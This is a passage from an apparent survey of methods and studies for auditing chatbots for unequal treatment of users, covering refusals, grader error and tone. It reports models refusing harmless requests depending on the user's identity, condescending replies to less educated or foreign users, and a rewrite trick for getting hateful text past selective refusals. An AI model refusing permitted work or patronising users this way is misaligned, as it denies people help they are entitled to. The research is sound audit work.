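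The study also shows that many audits mistakenly report a combination of attributes as a special case if it differs from the average more than either attribute does alone. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. By Pythagoras, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference even if the two effects simply add up. Rahul and colleagues simulated data in which no attributes interacted, and the usual criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs. Their own method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09 pairs. On the open models' real answers, it flagged 3.0% of pairs.

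A parity audit should still flag disadvantages that add up across attributes, even when the attributes don't interact. Suppose a chatbot refuses women two percentage points more often than average and people over 60 three points more often. If these effects add, it refuses women over 60 five points more often, which harms them as much as a five-point gap caused by an interaction. The 3.0% figure instead measures how much an audit of single attributes would have missed.

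The sum of the attributes' separate effects is also a less natural benchmark for refusals. If each of two attributes moves a chatbot slightly closer to refusing, it may refuse only when both are present. Rahul and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they rounded simulated answers to a questionnaire scale. The rounding created interactions, and their method raised at least one flag in 20% of datasets, although they had designed it to do so in 5%.

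### When the grader makes mistakes

Somebody or something has to label the replies. Suppose 5% of the replies to each of two groups are condescending, and the grader catches all of them. It also wrongly flags some of the other replies, 2% of those to the first group and 8% of those to the second. The measured rates are

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9% and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.6%.

The chatbot treats the groups equally, yet the audit finds a gap of 5.7 points. Collecting more replies only makes this spurious gap more statistically significant. With 1,000 replies per group, it is already more than four standard errors from zero.

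Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If p is the true rate in a group, a the grader's false alarm rate and b the share of true cases it misses, the measured rate exceeds the true one by

a(1 − p) − bp.

The error in a measured gap is the difference between the two groups' values of this expression. Unequal errors can therefore reverse a real gap. If 10% of the replies to the first group were condescending, its measured rate would be 11.8%, still below the second group's 12.6%. Equal error rates also distort gaps, since a grader that misses 20% of true cases and has a 5% false alarm rate for both groups makes every gap look a quarter smaller.

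A grader that is accurate overall can still make many more errors for some groups than for others. Crayton studied an automatic grader that checked whether six models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The study compared phrasings of a follow-up question, but the arithmetic is the same for groups of users. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the grader's F1 score was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across phrasings. This range is uncertain because its extremes come from 1 false alarm in 38 replies and 7 in 21. A larger test on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. One phrasing raised the measured rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points with the automatic grader, but by only 2.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, with the reference grader, another language model.

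If the auditor knows the error rates, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the second group, this gives (0.126 − 0.08)/0.92 = 0.05, the correct rate. But the auditor has to estimate a and b for every group. When Crayton tried such a correction with 48 labelled replies per phrasing, the 95% interval for one contrast ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. To estimate an 8% false alarm rate to within two points, an auditor needs about 700 hand-labelled replies that are not condescending. With the randomised design, about 3,000 labelled replies would provide that many for each two-attribute combination, since every reply counts towards 190 such combinations.

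*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper et al., 2026) proposes a remedy drawn directly from the theory, which is to multicalibrate the grader. The usual corrections assume that a grader's error rates stay the same from one population to another. Suppose that 30% of the replies a grader scores at 0.3 are condescending, so the score is calibrated overall. Half of these replies are about medicine, where only 10% are condescending, and half are about computers, where 50% are. The true rate is then 18% for a group whose replies at this score are 80% medical, and 42% for a group whose replies are 20% medical. The grader estimates 30% for both, which hides the 24-point gap. A grader multicalibrated by topic would score the medical replies 0.1 and the computing replies 0.5, and averaging these scores gives the right rate for each group.

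Linder and colleagues prove that when populations differ in this way, multicalibration on the relevant features is enough to give unbiased estimates, but ordinary calibration is not. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew as the populations diverged, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries.

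They caution that the labelled data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ. An auditor comparing subgroups of users therefore needs labelled replies to those subgroups, and any bias in the labels will carry over to the grader.

A single calibration for all groups is sometimes good enough. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a method for measuring how common certain content is on an online platform. A single calibration worked well for comparing countries but was less suitable for comparing topics, because images with the same score may, for example, be AI-generated more often in art than in home decoration.

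*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to graders that choose the better of two answers. Such graders tend to favour answers that are longer, appear in a certain position or come from their own model family. The study treats each tendency as miscalibration on a group of comparisons and corrects the grader's confidence using a numerical representation of the text. On five benchmarks, this reduced the biases and improved the grader's predictions of human preferences. The method can also reduce biases nobody has named, provided the representation captures the errors, but the guarantee is tighter for groups the developer specifies.

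An auditor can hide the user's identity from the grader, then use the user's attributes to calibrate the scores. Hiding the identity removes one source of unequal errors, though a reply may still reveal who the user is. Calibration works best when it includes the user's attributes.

In real traffic, the auditor often has to guess users' attributes as well, and better guesses don't always give better estimates of a gap. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested predictions of voters' race. Adding a language model's answers to recalibrated predictions raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. But all the recalibrated predictions, with or without a language model, gave more biased estimates of the two gaps studied than the original predictions did.

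### Refusals that disappear before scoring

Many bias evaluations discard refusals and score only the remaining replies. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what this removes. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about something like renting a room to the person, and another asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 replies.

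Only Llama 3.1 refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The North Korean prompts make up half the set, and their refusal rate is 0.19 above the overall rate, so a parity audit would measure a disparity of 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.1. The audit would easily detect this disparity, which an evaluation that drops refusals can't do.

Putting the refusals back didn't help. Kashif and colleagues scored them with seven tools (two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models). A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so the tools that could tell biased from unbiased replies mostly rated refusals as unbiased. Including them therefore made the model look less biased against North Koreans. With one tool, the rate of biased replies about North Koreans fell from 2.38 to 2.03 times the rate for Americans. One word list showed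 a larger disparity, but only because it contained "can", which its software extracted from "I can't". Each tool scores one reply at a time, but a difference in refusal rates is visible only across many replies.

Detecting refusals is error-prone too. Llama sometimes wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original search pattern missed. In the second set of prompts, fixing this raised the ratio of refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

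Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias of the remaining replies, and putting replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer in a separate category. Their study can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only one refusing model, with 8 billion parameters, and prompts about North Korea may trigger caution about sanctions. These limitations don't affect the argument about filtering.

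Leaving refusals out of the data also distorts comparisons of tone. Suppose two groups each send 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and the chatbot hedges in 10% of its answers to easy questions and 40% of its answers to hard ones. If it answers all of the first group's questions, it hedges in 25% of its replies. If it refuses half of the second group's hard questions, it hedges in 20% of the remaining replies, so the second group appears to get more confident answers. An auditor using counterfactual pairs can avoid this by comparing tone only on requests that the chatbot answered for both users.

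### The many dimensions of tone

A chatbot that never refuses can still treat users differently. For *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice while posing as eight kinds of user. Neither model refused, but some measures of tone varied with the user's identity. The researchers counted hedging, polite and negative words and scored overall sentiment. Comparing every pair of users on four such measures in both models would take 224 tests, of which about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

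Auditors can measure many aspects of a reply. Lucy and colleagues found differences in coherence, warmth, formality, length and assumptions about the user in reply suggestions and chatbot responses. Applying ten measures to the 760 two-attribute combinations from the randomised design would take 7,600 tests. With a Bonferroni correction, detecting a gap of the same size takes only about 28% more replies than with one measure. Checking the grader adds more work, because an auditor can't use its errors on warmth to estimate its errors on formality.

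Combining the measures into one index would require fewer tests, but differences could cancel out, for example if a chatbot is warmer towards older users but explains less to them. Rahul and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance between whole sets of answers, which counts a change in any direction but dilutes a change in a single answer. In simulations where only one answer changed, their method found 53% of the affected pairs, and nearly all its flags were correct. Testing each answer separately found 97%, but only about half of the flags were correct. An auditor who suspects a particular fault, such as condescension, should therefore measure it separately, and use a combined distance to look for faults nobody has thought of.

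### Unfair differences and wanted personalisation

A parity audit treats every difference between groups as a possible fault, but many people want some differences. Lucy and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether they would expect a system to give different groups the same replies (invariance) or adjust its replies to each group (adaptation). Those who favoured adaptation mentioned social norms, cultural differences and the courtesy of matching the other person's style. Others favoured invariance because they thought adaptation was unnecessary or too hard for a machine, or worried that it would rest on false assumptions.

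Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research focuses too much on treating groups identically. Of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 were built on the idea that a model should ignore group differences. But a good answer sometimes depends on those differences. For example, US law may require a shop to accommodate a job applicant's hijab but not a baseball cap. Their test suite therefore includes both questions on which a model should distinguish between groups and questions on which it should not. A model that ignores identity altogether would pass any parity audit but fail the first kind of question. They also separate questions of fact, such as what the law requires, from questions of value, such as whose under-representation deserves a remedy. An auditor can check factual answers against evidence, but has to state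 and defend a position on questions of value.

Whether a difference in answers is acceptable may depend on whether the user asked for personalisation. Someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" when asking about neighbourhoods may want the answer to reflect it, whereas someone who mentions a local charity has given no such signal. Kantharuban and colleagues found that both kinds of request shifted chatbots' recommendations. When users asked whether race had played a part, the replies tended to obscure its influence. Even requested personalisation could be poor. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the study.

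Invariant responses can also serve some groups better than others. In the same study, requests that gave no hint of race produced recommendations much like those for white users. A chatbot that gave everyone these default answers would pass a counterfactual comparison but suit white users best. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation might make answers more useful, but note that a name is an unreliable guide to a user's demographic group.

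The dispute matters least for false refusals. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to withhold a harmless answer because of the user's race or sex. The main exception is age, since a cocktail recipe may be fine for an adult and wrong for a child. Tone is harder to settle because the same feature can be welcome or insulting. Simpler language helps a user who says they are learning English, but it is condescending to a fluent speaker with a foreign name. A grader that measures only simplicity would give both replies the same score.

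## Experiments that vary the identity a chatbot is shown

A counterfactual comparison needs some way of telling the chatbot who is asking. Researchers have put identities into prompts in three places:

- in a description of the user, such as "I am a Muslim woman" followed by a question;
- in a persona the model has to adopt, as in "Answer as a Muslim woman would";
- in the request itself, as in "Write a joke about Muslim women".

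Only tests that describe the user measure directly how a chatbot treats the people who use it. A model that won't answer as a Muslim woman may be declining to stereotype one, and the person who asked could be anybody. Refusing to write the joke may be the right response. Those two kinds of test still show whether the names of certain groups trigger refusals, which matters because users often mention their own groups. But a gap found in one kind of test may not appear in another.

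### Biographies of the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The educated native speakers included a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and the less educated non-native speakers included Alexei, who fishes and repairs his old car in a small Russian village.

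A reply counted as a refusal if the model chose none of the listed answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused. An extra column shows what the refusal rate for less educated foreign users would be if the separate effects of education and origin were added together.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Foreign, more educated | Foreign, less educated | Sum of separate effects |
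|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 3.77 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0 |

For Claude, less education alone lowered the refusal rate by 0.31 points, and foreign origin alone raised it by 0.45 points. Together they raised it by 7.6 points. The choice of scale doesn't explain this difference, because adding the separate effects in percentage points and multiplying the odds of refusal both predict a rate of about 3.4%.

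An audit of one attribute at a time would have found a disparity but misidentified the users affected. With equal numbers of each type of user, Claude refused less educated users 3.4 percentage points more often than educated ones, and foreign users 4.2 points more often than Americans. Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography, but an auditor who saw only these differences might conclude that it refused them more often.

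Poole-Dayan and colleagues say the effects compound but report no test of the interaction. They also never varied all three attributes independently. One experiment crossed education with English proficiency, and others crossed education with country, so the "foreign" columns mix people from abroad with people whose English is poor.

Their most tightly controlled experiment described an American user and an Iranian user, and varied each one's education while keeping their hobbies and other details the same. On SciQ, Claude answered 94.1% of questions correctly for the educated American, 94.8% for the educated Iranian and 91.7% for the less educated American. If the effects of nationality and education simply added up, Claude would have scored 92.4% for the less educated Iranian, but it scored 69.3%. Refusals counted as incorrect, so they may explain part of the drop.

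The result partly held up in a second experiment, which used other biographies and included both sexes. Claude's SciQ score for less educated Iranians was about 80%, nine points below the sum of the separate effects, but its TruthfulQA score for the same users was almost five points above that sum. The educated biographies were adapted from real doctoral students' web pages and the others were mostly machine-written, so the biographies differed in more than education.

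Some of the refusals looked like safety refusals. When asked which bombs release more of their energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear" if it was shown no biography, but told a user described as a less educated Russian that it was not comfortable discussing explosives. In others, Claude assumed that the user would not understand. It told one user that the terminology was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to answer questions about anatomy, women's health, drugs and Judaism for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for other users.

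### How often Claude was condescending

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read replies by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language 43.74% of the time for less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users. The 43.74% seems to be a share of refusals rather than of all replies, because they say they labelled the responses "in the case of refusals". Claude refused about 7% of less educated users' questions, so on this reading about 3% of its replies to them were condescending refusals.

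The wording leaves some doubt, because a few of the published examples do answer the question. In one, Claude correctly tells Alexei that the diagram is a bar graph, but in mock-Russian English. Either way, the examples are insulting, and 3% would still be a serious fault in a widely used product.

The labelling is weaker evidence than the refusal counts. The paper gives no measure of agreement between annotators, and annotators could tell from a reply in imitation dialect which user it was for. The tone figure also pools all less educated users, so it can't show whether foreign origin and low education had a combined effect on tone.

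The biographies probably encouraged the imitation. Jimmy, the less educated Texan, says he "ain't got much book learnin'". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Later evidence suggests that models pick up a user's style. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 variants of real writing requests. The models mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality but not its misspellings, and the least fluent prompts got worse answers.

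Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the final version of their study in March 2026, but the models they tested came out in 2023 and 2024. The results are weak evidence of the size of any gap in those models' successors.

### Stated profiles and dialect

Users can also reveal their identity through the way they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who stated their race or nationality with users whose dialect implied it. A stated profile began, for example, "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The dialect versions changed only the instruction, rewriting it in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singaporean English (Singlish). The control, in standard English without a profile, also served as the implied white user.

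The models had to complete sentence fragments about gender, race, religion or politics. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B did, at these rates over 2,201 prompts per condition:

| User | Stated in a profile | Implied by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías attribute the high rates in the first column to safety filters that react to words such as "Black". The replies don't support this very well. Of the 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were requests for more context or for the rest of the prompt, which is a fairly reasonable response to a fragment such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". Explicit refusals were rare, with 7 for the Black profile and 15 for the white one.

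They count requests for clarification as refusals because the user doesn't get the sentence, and because everyone sent the same fragments. Those are good reasons to measure the inconvenience, and the 8.2-point difference between the Black and white profiles is evidence of unequal treatment. But the white profile also raised the rate by 16.2 points over the control, so about two-thirds of the increase for the Black profile also occurred with the white one. The stated job may have contributed, but the request for help probably did not, since the AAVE and Singlish versions also asked for help.

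Gemma refused AAVE requests slightly more often than standard English ones, and only Singlish clearly reduced refusals. Haq and Saldías's description of dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safeguards is therefore true only in comparison with the stated profiles.

The study tested for an interaction between race and the way the prompt signalled it, while sex and occupation stayed fixed. In the main model, which allows some prompts to be harder than others, the extra odds of refusal for Black users were much smaller with dialect than with a profile. A simpler regression found a weaker interaction that was not statistically significant. The refusal labels are more reliable. They came from a list of keywords, and two people who checked 504 replies found no false alarms and two or three missed refusals.

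The evidence on tone is limited. Gemma ended one reply to the Black salesman with "Good luck with your sales work", which Haq and Saldías interpret as performative helpfulness, but they did not count how often this happened. They also used a classifier to estimate the probability that a completion portrayed its subject negatively. The average differences between users were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these scores reflect how the model wrote about the topic more than how it addressed the user.

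### What tests on newer models measure

Several experiments on more recent models vary the user but measure something other than refusals. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and tested their emotional reasoning. Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of them, nearly always for the worse, and answers changed more often for disadvantaged users than for advantaged ones. The advantaged users were both wealthy and well connected, so the results can't separate the effect of wealth from that of connections.

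*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that a demographic profile made GPT-5.1's answers more stereotyped, while spreading the same information over a conversation reduced the effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements, names and conversation histories as cues to a user's identity. It found that identity strongly influenced answers when users mentioned it in the message itself, perhaps because the model treated this as a request for personalisation. Tests that state the user's identity in the message may therefore poorly predict how a memory feature affects answers.

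Other recent work counts refusals but doesn't vary the user. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions in nine languages (2 replies in 3,600), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Repeating the biography experiment on such questions might find no gap because there are almost no refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless prompts about biological research, and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Harmless prompts like these, which a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, would be a much better place to look for differences between users.

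Tone is also becoming easier to measure at scale. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a language model to grade replies, with a separate label for those that talk down to the user or assume low competence. The grader gives each reply only one main label, so a reply that is both patronising and dismissive counts as just one of these.

### Personas the model has to adopt

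In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied false refusals with 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a transgender woman". They asked 16 open-weight models how such a person would classify a text, using nine phrasings. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate politeness and rate offensiveness.

The average refusal rate was 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Models differed even more, with Llama 2 13B refusing 87% of the offensiveness prompts and Qwen2.5 32B refusing none. In a statistical comparison of the four factors, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. This ranking depends on which models the study included, because combining old models that refuse nearly everything with new ones that refuse nothing makes the other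 factors look small.

Adding a persona made a large difference in some models. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one. Across models, refusal rates on the two sensitive tasks were highest for the personas of a Black person (14.7%) and a white person (12.3%), compared with 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The high rate for the white persona suggests that mentioning race itself triggered refusals, whether or not the group was disadvantaged.

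Also, not all of these refusals were necessarily false. A model that declines to say how "a Black person" would rate a joke may be avoiding the implication that all Black people agree. This objection doesn't apply to the logic task, because the answer doesn't depend on who gives it. Refusals on that task came mostly from the two Llama 2 models.

Each persona had only one attribute, so the study provides no evidence about combinations. Its regression also assumes that a persona has the same effect in every model, although Qwen1.5 32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas, while the Llama models refused most often for racial ones. A program labeled refusals by searching for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", without human checks, so it would miss a refusal that begins politely and declines in the second sentence.

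*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of a study first released in 2025, had models complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as each of 627 women. Each persona had nine attributes, including age, race, education, religion and number of previous abortions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer as 107 of the personas at least once in three runs, and as 17 of them every time. GPT-5.4 gave valid answers for all 627.

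If every persona had been equally likely to be refused on each run, independently of the other runs, the expected number refused all three times would have been less than one. The refusals therefore seem to have depended on the persona's profile. They were more common for personas who were aged 15 to 18, had no high-school education, were very religious or had "Other" as their race. Some caution about a 15-year-old may be defensible, but a refusal based on religion is harder to justify.

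The study reports these patterns one attribute at a time and doesn't test whether, for example, very religious teenagers triggered more refusals than expected from the separate effects of age and religiosity. It could hardly have tested rare combinations, because few of the 627 personas share any particular set of attributes. Sharma and colleagues designed the experiment to study the questionnaire answers and report refusals mainly because profiles the model refuses drop out of the analysis.

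### Groups named in the request

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for harmful content about particular groups, such as an essay on why Canadians should not hold important jobs in technology. Refusing was usually the right response, so a low refusal rate means a group had less protection. They put 41 single groups into 800 templates, and 24 pairs, such as "Mexican men", into 400 of those templates.

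Among religious groups, all the models refused most often to attack Jews and Muslims, and least often to attack Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans always had one of the three highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French had low rates. Every model except GPT-4o protected transgender people more than men or women. This uneven protection also created a loophole, because when Llama agreed to write something hateful about one group, the researchers could usually get it to rewrite the text about a group it had refused to attack.

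For pairs of groups, the models mostly behaved as though one group determined the response. Suppose a model refuses 80% of such requests in general, 90% about Mexicans and 88% about transgender men. Adding both increases to the general rate predicts 98% for Mexican transgender men. Combining them on the odds scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, predicts about 94%. When both groups had high rates, Khorramrouz and Levy typically found that the pair's rate fell between them, which in this example would be between 88% and 90%, lower than both predictions. When only one group had a high rate, the pair's rate did not differ significantly from that group's rate.

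However, the refusal rate for Mexican women did not fall between the rates for Mexicans and for women, and in GPT-4o some pairs that included transgender people had higher refusal rates than transgender people as a whole. A check of gender alone would have missed the GPT-4o result, because that model showed no significant difference between gender groups. But Khorramrouz and Levy ran the experiment only once, and they compared pairs only with their component groups without testing the interaction itself.

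They used keywords to label about 72% of the replies as refusals, then asked each model to classify its own remaining replies. Two outside annotators checked 500 labels. The labels were accurate for full refusals (F1 score of about 0.98) but much less so for partial refusals and for compliance (about 0.55). The rates of full refusal are therefore more trustworthy than claims that a model complied fully or added a disclaimer.

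A high refusal rate is a problem when the requests are harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both refusal and compliance in 21 open-weight models, using more than seven million replies to four sets of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. The earlier Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage.

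This last case comes close to a test of how a model treats its users, because the speaker belongs to the group being discussed. Across the 21 models, those that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to block more harmful ones (correlation −0.03).

Al Hasan and Biswas also adjusted for some groups appearing in toxic prompts more often than others. They computed each group's refusal rates separately for harmless and toxic prompts, then averaged the two with the same weights for every group. The adjustment changed the rates by at most 1.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for a European model called Teuken. They studied one group attribute at a time.

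Their two graders, both language models, agreed closely about refusals of harmless prompts (the correlation between their rates was 0.99) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.36). In a human check of 50 cases where the graders disagreed, the annotator reportedly agreed with one grader 47 times and with the other 41 times. The check adds less than it seems to, because if the graders gave different labels in every case, one human label can't match both, and the two counts should total at most 50.

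Evidence from image editing also hints at combined effects. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT refused edits involving combined identities at different rates depending on whether the identities included "gay" or "straight". This difference does not show that the combination matters beyond sexual orientation. The study also sent identical requests five times, and the model did not always make the same decision. An auditor who sends each prompt once could mistake some of this variation for an effect of identity.

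### Do combined effects exceed the sum?

The studies differ in how much they can say about combinations of attributes.

| Study | Where identity enters | User or group attributes combined | Test of their interaction | Refusal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | User's biography | Two main attributes at a time | No, rates displayed | Model chose no answer |
| Haq and Saldías | User's profile or dialect | One | Not possible | Keywords with human check |
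| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Adopted persona | One | Not possible | Opening phrases |
| Sharma and colleagues | Adopted persona | Nine | No, single-attribute patterns only | Complete refusals |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Group in request | Two | No, pairs compared with single groups | Keywords and the model itself, with human check |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Group in request | One | Not possible | Two language models |

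Only Claude 3 Opus showed a strong sign of a combined effect on users larger than the sum of the separate effects. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone in the same experiment. Llama 3's refusal rate for less educated foreign users was 0.8 points above the sum, a difference that could be due to chance. When the identity was in the request, combined effects were usually smaller than the sum. The evidence shows that refusals can depend on a combination of attributes, but not that this is common or that it usually makes things worse.

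A large interaction also need not mean that people with both attributes fare much worse than people with neither. On SciQ, Llama 3 scored 67.4% for the educated American, 77.0% for the educated Iranian, 74.3% for the less educated American and 66.0% for the less educated Iranian. The last score is 18 points lower than it would be if the separate effects of nationality and education added up, but only 1.4 points lower than the score for the educated American.

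None of these experiments provides a usable test of tone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report one condescension rate for less educated users as a whole, and the other studies either don't measure condescension or don't vary two attributes of the user.

The Claude result is uncertain mainly because the test used so few biographies. Nearly two thousand questions make each refusal rate precise for those biographies, but asking more questions wouldn't show how well they represent everyone with the same attributes. Claude's SciQ score was about 80% for the less educated Iranian biographies in one experiment and 69% for the only such biography in another.

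Suppose refusal rates typically vary by four points between biographies of the same type. With four biographies for each of the four types of user, the standard error of the excess over the sum would be four points, and the observed excess was 7.4. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 64 biographies per type. A new experiment could keep the total number of questions the same by asking fewer per biography.

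## Evidence from real chatbot traffic and developers' own tests

The biography experiments combined invented users with exam questions. A company that runs a chatbot can test with real requests instead, and it controls what the model knows about each user. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had ChatGPT models answer real requests again with different names given for the user, then compared the answers.

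### Replaying real requests under different names

ChatGPT can get a user's name from Memory, a feature that stores facts from earlier chats, or from custom instructions, a short profile the user writes. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

The team analysed 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. GPT-4o, which was also the grader, had sorted a much larger collection into 66 common tasks in nine domains. The tasks included debugging code, writing a cover letter and identifying medical symptoms. Only 30% of prompts fitted any task, so the team also kept a random sample of 100,000 prompts for overall results.

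To compare genders, the team used 30 names that are common in the United States and almost always belong to one sex. To compare races, it used 320 names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). A model answered each prompt for users with two random names from each group, which gave four pairs of replies for any two groups. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

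### Subtracting chance differences

The grader saw a request and two replies, but not which reply went to whom. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would go to whom. The pair counted as a forward stereotype if the model had actually assigned the replies that way, and as a reverse stereotype if it had assigned them the opposite way. The study's measure is the forward rate minus the reverse rate.

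The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, even for the same user. In one of the study's examples, a request for "ECE" projects, ChatGPT sometimes took the abbreviation to mean education and sometimes engineering. If half of the replies are about education whatever the user's name, a quarter of all pairs will still match the stereotype by chance.

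| Reply to the woman | Reply to the man | Name has no effect | Education in 60% of replies to women, 50% to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Engineering | 25% | 30% |
| Engineering | Education | 25% | 20% |
| Same subject for both | Same subject for both | 50% | 50% |
| Forward minus reverse | | 0 | 10 points |

In the last column, the net rate equals the gap between 60% and 50%. This always holds when there are two kinds of reply. If a share p of women's replies and a share q of men's are about education, the net rate is

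p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

The measure is therefore an ordinary parity gap for such requests, but for requests with many possible answers it depends on what the grader considers a harmful stereotype.

When the team told the grader which reply went to which group, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the team swapped the groups. The final instructions therefore hid the groups. The team also replaced names in the replies with a placeholder, and showed each pair in both orders because the grader tended to favour one position.

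### How often the replies were stereotyped

On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, the reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate across tasks, so chance explains little of what the grader found.

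Human judgements support the gender results well. For about 50 pairs of replies, 40 people each answered much the same question given to the grader, and their average ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.86. In one pair, the model told a user named Stephanie that "RRSO" is an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes, but gave a user named Robert a list of possible meanings that began with "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". The grader and most of the human raters labelled this a harmful stereotype.

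OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the study, also states that fewer than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That percentage leaves out cases where the name made no difference, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1%. Neither figure covers differences that are unwelcome but not stereotyped.

Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the model learned the name from Memory as when it learned it from custom instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT receives custom instructions with a warning that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Stating gender directly, as in "I'm a woman. I live in Canada", produced fewer stereotypes than a female name did. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, by contrast, stated race changed recommendations more than indirect cues did. An explicit statement of identity may therefore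 not always be the harshest test.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four of the models with earlier versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, the final models' stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower, though other late changes to the models may have contributed. Part of the improvement may also come from more reliable answers, because replies can't differ by gender if both users get the same correct answer. For the question "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony one about chromosomes. The final version gave both the result of dividing 44 by 4, which is 11.

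### Searching for features of the replies

The team found no significant differences in reply quality. GPT-4o used a 1-to-5 scale to rate GPT-4o mini's replies to the 100,000 random prompts on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity, and tone and politeness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between genders and by at most 0.15% between races.

A five-point scale can miss small differences in style, and someone has to choose the criteria beforehand. The team therefore developed the Bias Enumeration Algorithm, which looks for differences nobody has specified:

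1. Show the grader seven prompts at a time, each with a reply from both groups, and ask for recurring differences in at most six words, such as "uses simpler language". Repeat with other prompts.
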